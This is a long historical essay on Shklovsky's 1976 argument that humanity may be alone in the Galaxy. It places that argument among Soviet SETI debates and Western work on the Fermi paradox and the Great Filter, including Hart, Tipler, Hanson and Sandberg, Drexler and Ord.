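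Astronomers saw a nova in the constellation Cygnus in August 1975. Barnard's star is six light years away and about 60 degrees from the nova in the sky, so a signal sent from there when the nova became visible should reach Earth about three years after the nova's light. In 1978, on the dates Makovetsky had calculated, the RATAN-600 radio telescope in the North Caucasus observed Barnard's star and detected no signal.

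Petrovich worked on signals weaker than the receiver's own noise. He proposed that a sender could encode a message in the differences between neighbouring time intervals or frequencies, so that the gas between the stars would distort it less. An astronomer looking only for strong, steady signals would miss such a signal.

This work undermines Shklovsky's claim that existing radio telescopes were good enough to pick up signals from several hundred light years away. A sensitive enough telescope can still miss a signal if it is pointed at the wrong star, tuned to the wrong frequency or used on the wrong day. But his argument from cosmic miracles is harder to answer in this way, because a Dyson sphere gives off heat in every direction all the time, whether or not its builders want to communicate. The infrared surveys have since made that argument even harder to answer, at least for whole galaxies.

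The dispute had also reached the general public. In 1977 *Znanie–Sila* printed "Are we alone in Cosmos?" by Stanisław Lem, the Polish science fiction writer and philosopher, with a reply from Shklovsky. Gindilis and Gurvits list this exchange among the debates over the uniqueness hypothesis but do not describe the arguments. Mentsin discusses Lem's *Solaris* (1961), a novel about a thinking ocean that humans cannot understand, but Lem wrote it fifteen years before Shklovsky's article, so it can't be used to establish what Lem objected to in 1977.

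### The astrosociological paradox

According to Gindilis and Gurvits, these debates showed that the field needed more rigorous estimates of the number of civilisations. One of the new estimates supported Shklovsky's case. In 1983 Mukhin, who had criticised him for assuming that life is rare, proposed with Marochnik that it arises only in a narrow ring of the Galaxy. Stars in this ring circle the centre at nearly the same rate as the spiral arms, so they rarely pass through an arm. Mukhin and Marochnik took the time between such passages as the lifetime of a civilisation. If they were right, most of the Galaxy's stars can be ruled out as places where life arises, far more than Shklovsky could rule out with his argument about double stars.

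In 1988 Lev Gindilis, the scientific secretary of the Academy's search section, published a detailed analysis of what Soviet writers called the astrosociological paradox. Gindilis and Gurvits define it as a conflict between the idea that there are many civilisations and the lack of any observed sign of their activity in space, such as radio signals. Its strongest form, which concerns the lack of any trace of visitors on Earth, is the Fermi paradox.

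Gindilis and Gurvits base one side of this conflict, the belief in many civilisations, on the "Copernicus–Bruno principle" rather than on an observation. The principle holds that the Earth has no special place in the Universe.

Lipunov appeals to the same idea when he finds it incredible that a uniform Universe should produce only one civilisation, near an ordinary star in an ordinary galaxy. But uniform laws mean only that the same causes have the same effects everywhere, and those effects can still be rare. If a civilisation arises in one galaxy out of a hundred billion, a universe with a hundred billion similar galaxies will contain about one civilisation, and its inhabitants will find nothing unusual about their star. Shklovsky could therefore accept everything Copernicus and Bruno said about the Earth's place and still conclude that we are alone.

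### Would we recognise a signal?

Viktory Shvartsman (1945–1987) questioned whether astronomers could say they had seen no sign of other civilisations. An experienced observer, he led a search for artificial light signals at the Special Astrophysical Observatory, with equipment that, according to Gindilis and Gurvits, could record changes in brightness lasting a ten-millionth of a second. At the 1975 meeting he gave one talk on using this equipment to look for supercivilisations and another on whether CETI is a problem for astrophysics or for culture as a whole. An article with almost the same title as the second talk appeared in 1986.

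Shvartsman argued that we assume other civilizations would use radio without knowing who would be transmitting, what about or why. Mentsin reports that Shvartsman called this "natural-science chauvinism", because we picture the inhabitants of other worlds as research scientists like ourselves. A message might instead resemble a work of art, which people can appreciate at many levels, or a game that becomes steadily more complicated and gradually draws us in. In a passage that Lipunov quotes, Shvartsman points out that the methods of modern science are only about 400 years old. He expected the meaning of "science" to change as much by the thirtieth century as it had over the previous thousand years.

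Mentsin describes this as a turn to scepticism like Shklovsky's. But Shklovsky doubted that anyone was there, while Shvartsman, according to Lipunov, believed that we have long been receiving signals without realising they are artificial.

That belief contradicts the presumption of naturalness, and it is very hard to test, because if a message can look exactly like a natural phenomenon, no observation could count against Shvartsman's view. His warning about radio is still reasonable, but it applies to messages and not to waste heat, because a civilisation turns its energy into heat whether it spends it on art and games or on physics.

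### An evolutionary dead end

In the chapter on extraterrestrial civilisations in his memoir, Shklovsky doesn't answer any of these critics or mention the 1976 article. He places Sagan on the "extreme rosy-optimistic flank" of the field and criticises Kardashev's belief in the unlimited progress of human society. He hopes his toast on Lake Sevan made some people more optimistic. He then adds that the voices of the "pessimists" are growing louder, says this is another story, and ends the chapter.

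He told that story in his last article, published in the magazine *Zemlya i Vselennaya* ("Earth and Universe") in 1985. Sonoma State University's biographical page dates his death to 3 March 1985, and Lipunov calls the article posthumous. Lipunov recalls that it was very hard to get into print and appeared only because Shklovsky was dying. This is the closest thing to a report of censorship in the affair, but Lipunov doesn't say who held the article up or why.

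According to Lipunov, Shklovsky gave up the uniqueness hypothesis in this article and proposed that intelligence may be a dead-end branch of evolution. He called the Earth a cemetery of species, because about a billion have evolved here and only about two million are alive now. Some of the extinct species had developed one feature to excess, as dinosaurs did with body mass, and intelligence might be another such feature. If so, technological civilisations would arise, grow very fast for a short time and perish before they noticed one another. Lipunov thinks the idea came from Arkady and Boris Strugatsky's novel *A Billion Years Before the End of the World*, in which a law of nature obstructs the growth of knowledge.

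In 1976 Shklovsky had argued that we see no sign of other civilisations because they hardly ever arise, but in 1985 his explanation was that they don't last. In Drake's formula, this moved the difficulty from the factors for planets and life to L, the lifetime of a civilisation, which had already worried him in 1965. If Sagan's other figures are correct and civilisations last 1,000 years, there are about a hundred in the Galaxy at any time, typically thousands of light years apart, so most would die out before a signal reached their nearest neighbour.

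The new view is much worse news for humanity, because if all civilisations die young, ours probably will too. Under the earlier view, that civilisations hardly ever arise, ours may be the only one and still have a long future. The accusation that Shklovsky did not believe in progress was beside the point in 1976 but fair by 1985.

The new argument is also weaker in one respect. On Sagan's figures, a civilisation arises in the Galaxy every ten years, or a billion in ten billion years. If even a few had survived and kept growing, we might expect to see cosmic miracles, so whatever destroys civilisations would have to do so almost without exception. Lipunov argued that the cause has to be the same for all of them, and that nuclear war or an ecological catastrophe would not be enough because conditions differ from planet to planet. Shklovsky didn't name a cause that would apply to all civilisations.

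The cemetery of species shows that species die, but not that they die quickly. Animal species in the fossil record typically lasted between one and ten million years. If technological species last that long, L is close to the value Sagan used to get a million civilisations, and many of them would have had time to cross the Galaxy. Shklovsky's argument works only if intelligence is far more dangerous to a species than size was to the dinosaurs, which flourished for more than 150 million years.

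Shklovsky admitted that his conception was "rather non-optimistic", in Lipunov's translation. At the end of the article, he considered the alternative that intelligence comes from some principle beyond matter, which he identified with the old idea of God. He thought many people would find this more hopeful and even more moral, but he rejected it as incompatible with science. He wrote that forgetting we are part of a material world only "creates false optimistic illusions".

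## Where does his argument belong in the history of the Fermi paradox and the Great Filter?

In 1950, over lunch at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was, meaning extraterrestrials. The Galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of a civilisation around each one should produce many civilisations, and some should have had time to reach us or do something we could see. The conflict between this expectation and the lack of evidence is the Fermi paradox. Fermi published nothing on the subject. According to Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" II*, he accepted that other civilisations might exist, and supposed that travel between the stars was not feasible or that nobody had found the Earth. Others concluded that nobody is there, and Shklovsky was among the first.

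### Missing works and missing visitors

The Western argument closest to Shklovsky's came three years before his article. Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, estimated that the Galaxy has 40,000 technological civilisations if each lasts 100,000 years, and asked why astronomers see no sign of them. Like Dyson, he expected the waste heat from engineering on the scale of a star or galaxy to be visible. He also thought that somebody, somewhere, will at some time do whatever the laws of physics allow.

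This is the same evidence as Shklovsky's missing cosmic miracles, but von Hoerner preferred a different explanation. He suspected that technology leads to crises such as overpopulation and nuclear war, and that the survivors become too stable and sober to want great projects. Gindilis and Gurvits list von Hoerner among the participants at Byurakan in 1971, so Shklovsky may have heard the argument from him there, though there is no evidence that he did.

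The American astronomer Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from the fact that no beings from space live on Earth now, which he called Fact A. He argued that if the Galaxy had other civilisations, some would have settled it and would be here. He then tried to rule out the other explanations of Fact A.

One of these is that interstellar travel is too difficult. Hart considered a ship of mass M travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 0.005Mc<sup>2</sup>. Fusing a mass F of hydrogen releases 0.007Fc<sup>2</sup>, and he assumed that a third of this would go into moving the ship. The ship therefore needs 2.14 times its own mass in fuel to reach full speed. It must also carry fuel to slow down, so its mass at departure must be nearly ten times (3.14 × 3.14) its final mass. Hart thought this a modest requirement.

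Lack of time is unlikely to explain why nobody has reached Earth. Hart calculated that settlers who never paused would cross most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years, and that stops would roughly double this. For lack of time to be the explanation, any other civilisation would have had to set out less than about two million years ago, which would be a remarkable coincidence in a Galaxy ten billion years old. Later work makes the coincidence more remarkable. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, cites calculations that the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is 1.9 ± 0.7 billion years older than the Earth.

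The inhabitants of some planet may prefer contemplation to travel, but Hart's best argument is that every civilisation would have to keep that preference for hundreds of thousands of years to explain why none have reached Earth. The same objection applies to Kardashev's reply to Shklovsky that civilisations have little reason to spread.

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's settlers with machines. If a civilisation launched one probe that could copy itself from local materials, the copies could eventually visit every star. Nobody has seen such a probe in the solar system, so Tipler concluded that nobody else has ever existed to build one. His *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) answers the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence by insisting that "they aren't here" is a fact. But the absence of settlers is much more certain than the absence of probes, because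 nobody has searched the asteroid belt well enough to rule out small machines.

Tipler repeated the argument for a wider audience in April 1981. Drake replied in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (Physics Today, March 1982), objecting to "the readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". A probe travelling at 100 kilometres per second would bring its builders no results for perhaps 100,000 years. A faster one, at a tenth of the speed of light, would take about 10<sup>22</sup> joules to launch, as much energy as the United States produced in a century. Drake thought other civilisations would rather improve their own planets and build space colonies nearby.

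The energy required is prohibitive for us, but the Sun gives off 10<sup>22</sup> joules in about 25 microseconds, so the amount would be negligible for a type II civilisation. Jonathan Katz, an astrophysicist writing in the same issue, made the stronger objection that nobody knows how to build a machine that turns rocks into rockets, and perhaps nobody ever will.

| | Hart (1975) | Tipler (1980) | Shklovsky (1976) |
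|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Settlers on Earth | Self-copying probes in the solar system | Cosmic miracles anywhere |
| Travel | Living beings can cross between stars | Machines can cross between stars and copy themselves | Not needed for works around one star, but needed to transform a galaxy |
| Motive | At least one civilisation wants to settle the Galaxy | At least one releases probes | At least one keeps increasing its use of energy |
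| Detection | We would notice settlers | We would notice probes | We would recognise huge works from far away |
| Reach | Our Galaxy | Our Galaxy, unless probes cross between galaxies | Every galaxy we can observe, as it was when its light left |

Shklovsky needed to assume less about travel than Hart or Tipler, since a civilisation can build a Dyson sphere without leaving its own star. His argument also covers other galaxies, whereas Hart's Fact A is evidence about Andromeda only if its inhabitants can cross 2.5 million light years. But Shklovsky relied much more on our instruments. His argument doesn't rule out a civilisation that settled every planet but used little energy, while Hart's does.

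There is no good evidence that Hart and Shklovsky influenced each other. Hart cited *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966) as an example of the optimism he was attacking, and he wrote before Shklovsky's article appeared. Shklovsky could have read Hart's paper before the October 1975 meeting, but in Kukharenko's account he argued from double stars and the progress of astronomy, not from the absence of visitors. They probably reached similar conclusions independently. Like Hart, Tipler cited the 1966 book, listing it among his references when he replied to his critics in *Physics Today*.

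### Sagan's reply to the sceptics

In 1981 Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he ended NASA's SETI funding for the following year. Sagan responded with *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1982), an international petition in *Science* for a coordinated radio search. The search would cost a few million dollars a year for one or two decades and be more than a million times as thorough as all previous searches together.

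Sagan noted that some people inferred that no other civilisations exist from the apparent absence of "a major reworking of the Galaxy", and others from the absence of colonists in the solar system. He replied that both inferences extrapolate far from present conditions on Earth, whereas a radio search assumes only that other civilisations have done what ours has already done. He concluded that only an experiment could settle the matter, and that a priori arguments should not replace one.

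Sagan was right that we should search, but Shklovsky's argument already rested partly on an observation, that no civilisation has visibly reworked the Galaxy, though his expectation that civilisations would grow was a priori. A radio search also relies on civilisations lasting long enough for one within range to be transmitting at the right time.

Sixty-eight other people signed the petition, including Drake, Kardashev and von Hoerner. Shklovsky signed it too, six years after his article. His signature shows that he still thought the search worth making, whereas Hart had called an extensive radio search probably a waste of time and money. It was not a retraction, because the signatories stated that they held a wide variety of opinions on how many civilisations exist. They included Benjamin Zuckerman, who edited a book with Hart on the absence of extraterrestrials.

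Sagan also studied, with William Newman, how long colonisation would take. In their 1981 model, as Drake (1985) describes it, settlers spread through a galaxy much as a gas diffuses, so the frontier can move far more slowly than the ships. Eric Jones of Los Alamos, another signatory, found that it would still move quickly enough. In one case described in Heppenheimer's *Toward Distant Suns* (1979), Jones let a population grow by 0.5% a year when small and set emigration at only a millionth of that rate. With ships travelling at 5% of the speed of light, the settlers crossed the Galaxy in roughly 100 million years.

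Slow diffusion could explain why nobody has reached Earth, but not why we see no Dyson spheres, which a civilisation could build at home. In 1983 Sagan and Newman argued that civilisations either destroy themselves or lose their taste for territory and aggression. That would explain both absences, but only if it were true of nearly all civilisations.

### Hanson's Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) combined the two absences, writing that neither the Earth and the solar system nor anything else we can see looks colonised. He also pointed out that astronomers have been very successful at explaining stars and galaxies by simple "dead" physical processes. Hanson could therefore treat the success of Shklovsky's rule, the presumption of naturalness, as evidence.

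Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space:

1. the right star system;
2. a molecule that reproduces, such as RNA;
3. simple cells;
4. complex cells;
5. sexual reproduction;
6. many-celled life;
7. tool-using animals with big brains;
8. our present stage;
9. an explosion of colonisation.

The chance of completing all the steps is the product of the probabilities of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. The Great Filter is whatever makes this product so small.

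If each of N independent sites has a probability p of producing a visible expansion by now, the probability that none does is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which is very close to e<sup>−Np</sup> when p is small. This falls below 5% when Np is greater than ln 20, or about 3. So if 10<sup>11</sup> sites in the Galaxy have produced no visible expansion, p is below about 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> at 95% confidence.

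This limit applies to the whole product, not to any single step. One step might have a probability of 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> while all the others are certain. Or nine steps might each have a probability of about 7%, so that none looks especially difficult.

The limit becomes tighter if we count other galaxies. In the infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies, astronomers found none whose inhabitants were using most of its starlight. If each galaxy has 10<sup>11</sup> sites, the chance that a site produces a civilisation of that kind is below about 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. Hanson's figure was lower, about 10<sup>−22</sup> per star, because he expected colonists to cross between galaxies at close to the speed of light. He pointed out that even if life arose only once in each galaxy, the rest of the filter would still need explaining, since nobody has arrived from any other galaxy either. Shklovsky's minimum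 claim, that we are alone in the Galaxy or the local system, would therefore have left too much unexplained for Hanson.

### Behind us or ahead?

In 1976 Shklovsky thought the hard steps were the formation of planets and the origin of life, which we have already passed. In his last article he placed the difficulty in our future, because he thought intelligent species destroy themselves.

Sagan gave each star about a 1% chance of producing a technical civilisation. On that estimate, if the chance of a visible expansion is below 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per star, a civilisation like ours has less than about three chances in a billion of getting that far. But if the earlier steps are as improbable as Shklovsky first believed, they can account for the empty sky by themselves, and we can't infer anything about our prospects from the limit. In an online discussion in 1996, Hanson put our chance of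 passing the filter at 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> if it is still ahead. Failure wouldn't necessarily mean extinction, since a civilisation that survived but stayed at home would also fail to pass the filter.

Finding life elsewhere would therefore be bad news, and finding none would be mildly reassuring. If life began independently on Mars, for example, its origin is probably easy, so more of the filter has to lie at other steps, perhaps ones still ahead of us.

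Hanson thought the biological steps were the most likely place for the filter. The biologist Leonard Ornstein had made a similar argument in Physics Today in 1982. He argued that evolution has tried only a tiny sample of the possible genetic messages, so it may easily have produced some things only once in the universe. His admittedly facetious estimate made another civilisation a trillion times less likely than Drake's did.

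Sagan thought the origin of life almost certain partly because life began early on Earth. Hanson answered this objection with an example about locks. Suppose a burglar has one hour to open five locks in order, and that by trial and error they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The burglar almost always fails, but when he succeeds, the last three locks take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, even though the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. We could only have evolved on a planet where every step succeeded in time, so the speed of a step on Earth is poor evidence of how easy it was.

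In 2025 Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright questioned this model. They argued that complex life may have appeared when it did because the Earth had only then become suitable for it, for instance as oxygen built up. In that case the later steps need not be improbable, which would remove some of the best candidates for a filter behind us, though the origin of life could still be one.

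### Does uncertainty remove the paradox?

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the paradox comes from mishandling uncertainty. They say people multiply single best guesses for the factors in Drake's formula, then treat the result as an expectation that the lack of evidence for other civilizations contradicts.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives, as its simplest example, a calculation that multiplies nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its middle value, 0.1, the product is one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about a hundred civilisations, and the probability of none is about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny. A calculation that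 uses only the middle values leaves out this possibility.

For the real formula, they gave the rate at which life arises an uncertainty with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average number of civilisations in the Galaxy came out at 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. They put the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy at 52%, and in the observable universe at 38%. When they instead combined estimates from the published literature at random, they got 30% and 10%. They then asked how much different observations should change the higher figures:

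| Observation | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No type III civilisation in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The fourth row uses Shklovsky's kind of evidence and the last uses Hart's. The comparison unfairly favours Hart's, which looks far stronger. For the galaxies, Sandberg and colleagues allowed a 50% chance that type III civilisations are impossible, so even a perfect survey could at most double the odds that we are alone. They also gave each civilisation only a 1% chance of becoming type III. Their main formula for settlement doesn't similarly allow for civilisations that never leave home.

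Mukhin had objected that our ignorance of how life began does not show that life is rare. In Sandberg and colleagues' analysis, that ignorance was still enough to make it a serious possibility that we are alone, even before anyone had searched the sky. Their analysis also favours Shklovsky's 1976 view over his last one. Because the origin of life is much more uncertain than the lifetime of civilisations, finding no sign of other civilisations lowers the median estimate for the share of suitable planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, but lowers the median estimate for the lifetime of civilisations by a factor of no more than about 2. They therefore conclude that the paradox gives us little reason to expect an early extinction.

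This depends on the uncertainty about life being as large as they think. They concede that the conclusion could change if the uncertainty in the past factors shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. In 2025 the astronomer David Kipping found odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly in conditions like the early Earth's. He used an estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, and allowed for the fact that we could only have evolved on a planet where life started in time. If he is right, the probability of life starting on such planets is less likely to be extremely low. But he noted that those conditions may themselves be rare, in which case Shklovsky's first explanation could still be correct.

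### How later writers have treated him

Among Russian writers, Lipunov (1998), in *Fermi's Paradox*, equates the absence of cosmic miracles with the Fermi paradox and says that Shklovsky could have reached his final conclusion before the space age. This is only partly fair, because although Fermi needed no telescope to ask his question, Shklovsky could not claim that the sky was free of miracles until astronomers had surveyed it. Gindilis and Gurvits treat Shklovsky mainly as the founder of Soviet SETI, whose book reached a seventh Russian edition in 2006. They treat the uniqueness hypothesis as one debate among many.

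Western writers on the Fermi paradox and the Great Filter have mostly left Shklovsky out. Hanson cites Hart, Tipler, Dyson, and Sagan and Newman in his 1998 essay, but not Shklovsky. Sandberg and colleagues don't cite him either. Ćirković includes the failure to detect astroengineering in a broader version of the Fermi paradox, which is very close to Shklovsky's argument, but he credits the phrase "absence of cosmic miracles" to Lem. Mukhin dates Shklovsky's use of "cosmic miracle" to 1962, so Shklovsky probably deserves the credit.

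This is probably because he published the argument in a Russian philosophy journal, while English readers knew him from his 1966 book. One contributor to Edge, explaining a change of mind about extraterrestrials, now takes seriously the possibility that "Sagan and Shklovskii were wrong" and that we are the only advanced civilisation in the universe, which Shklovsky himself had proposed in 1976.
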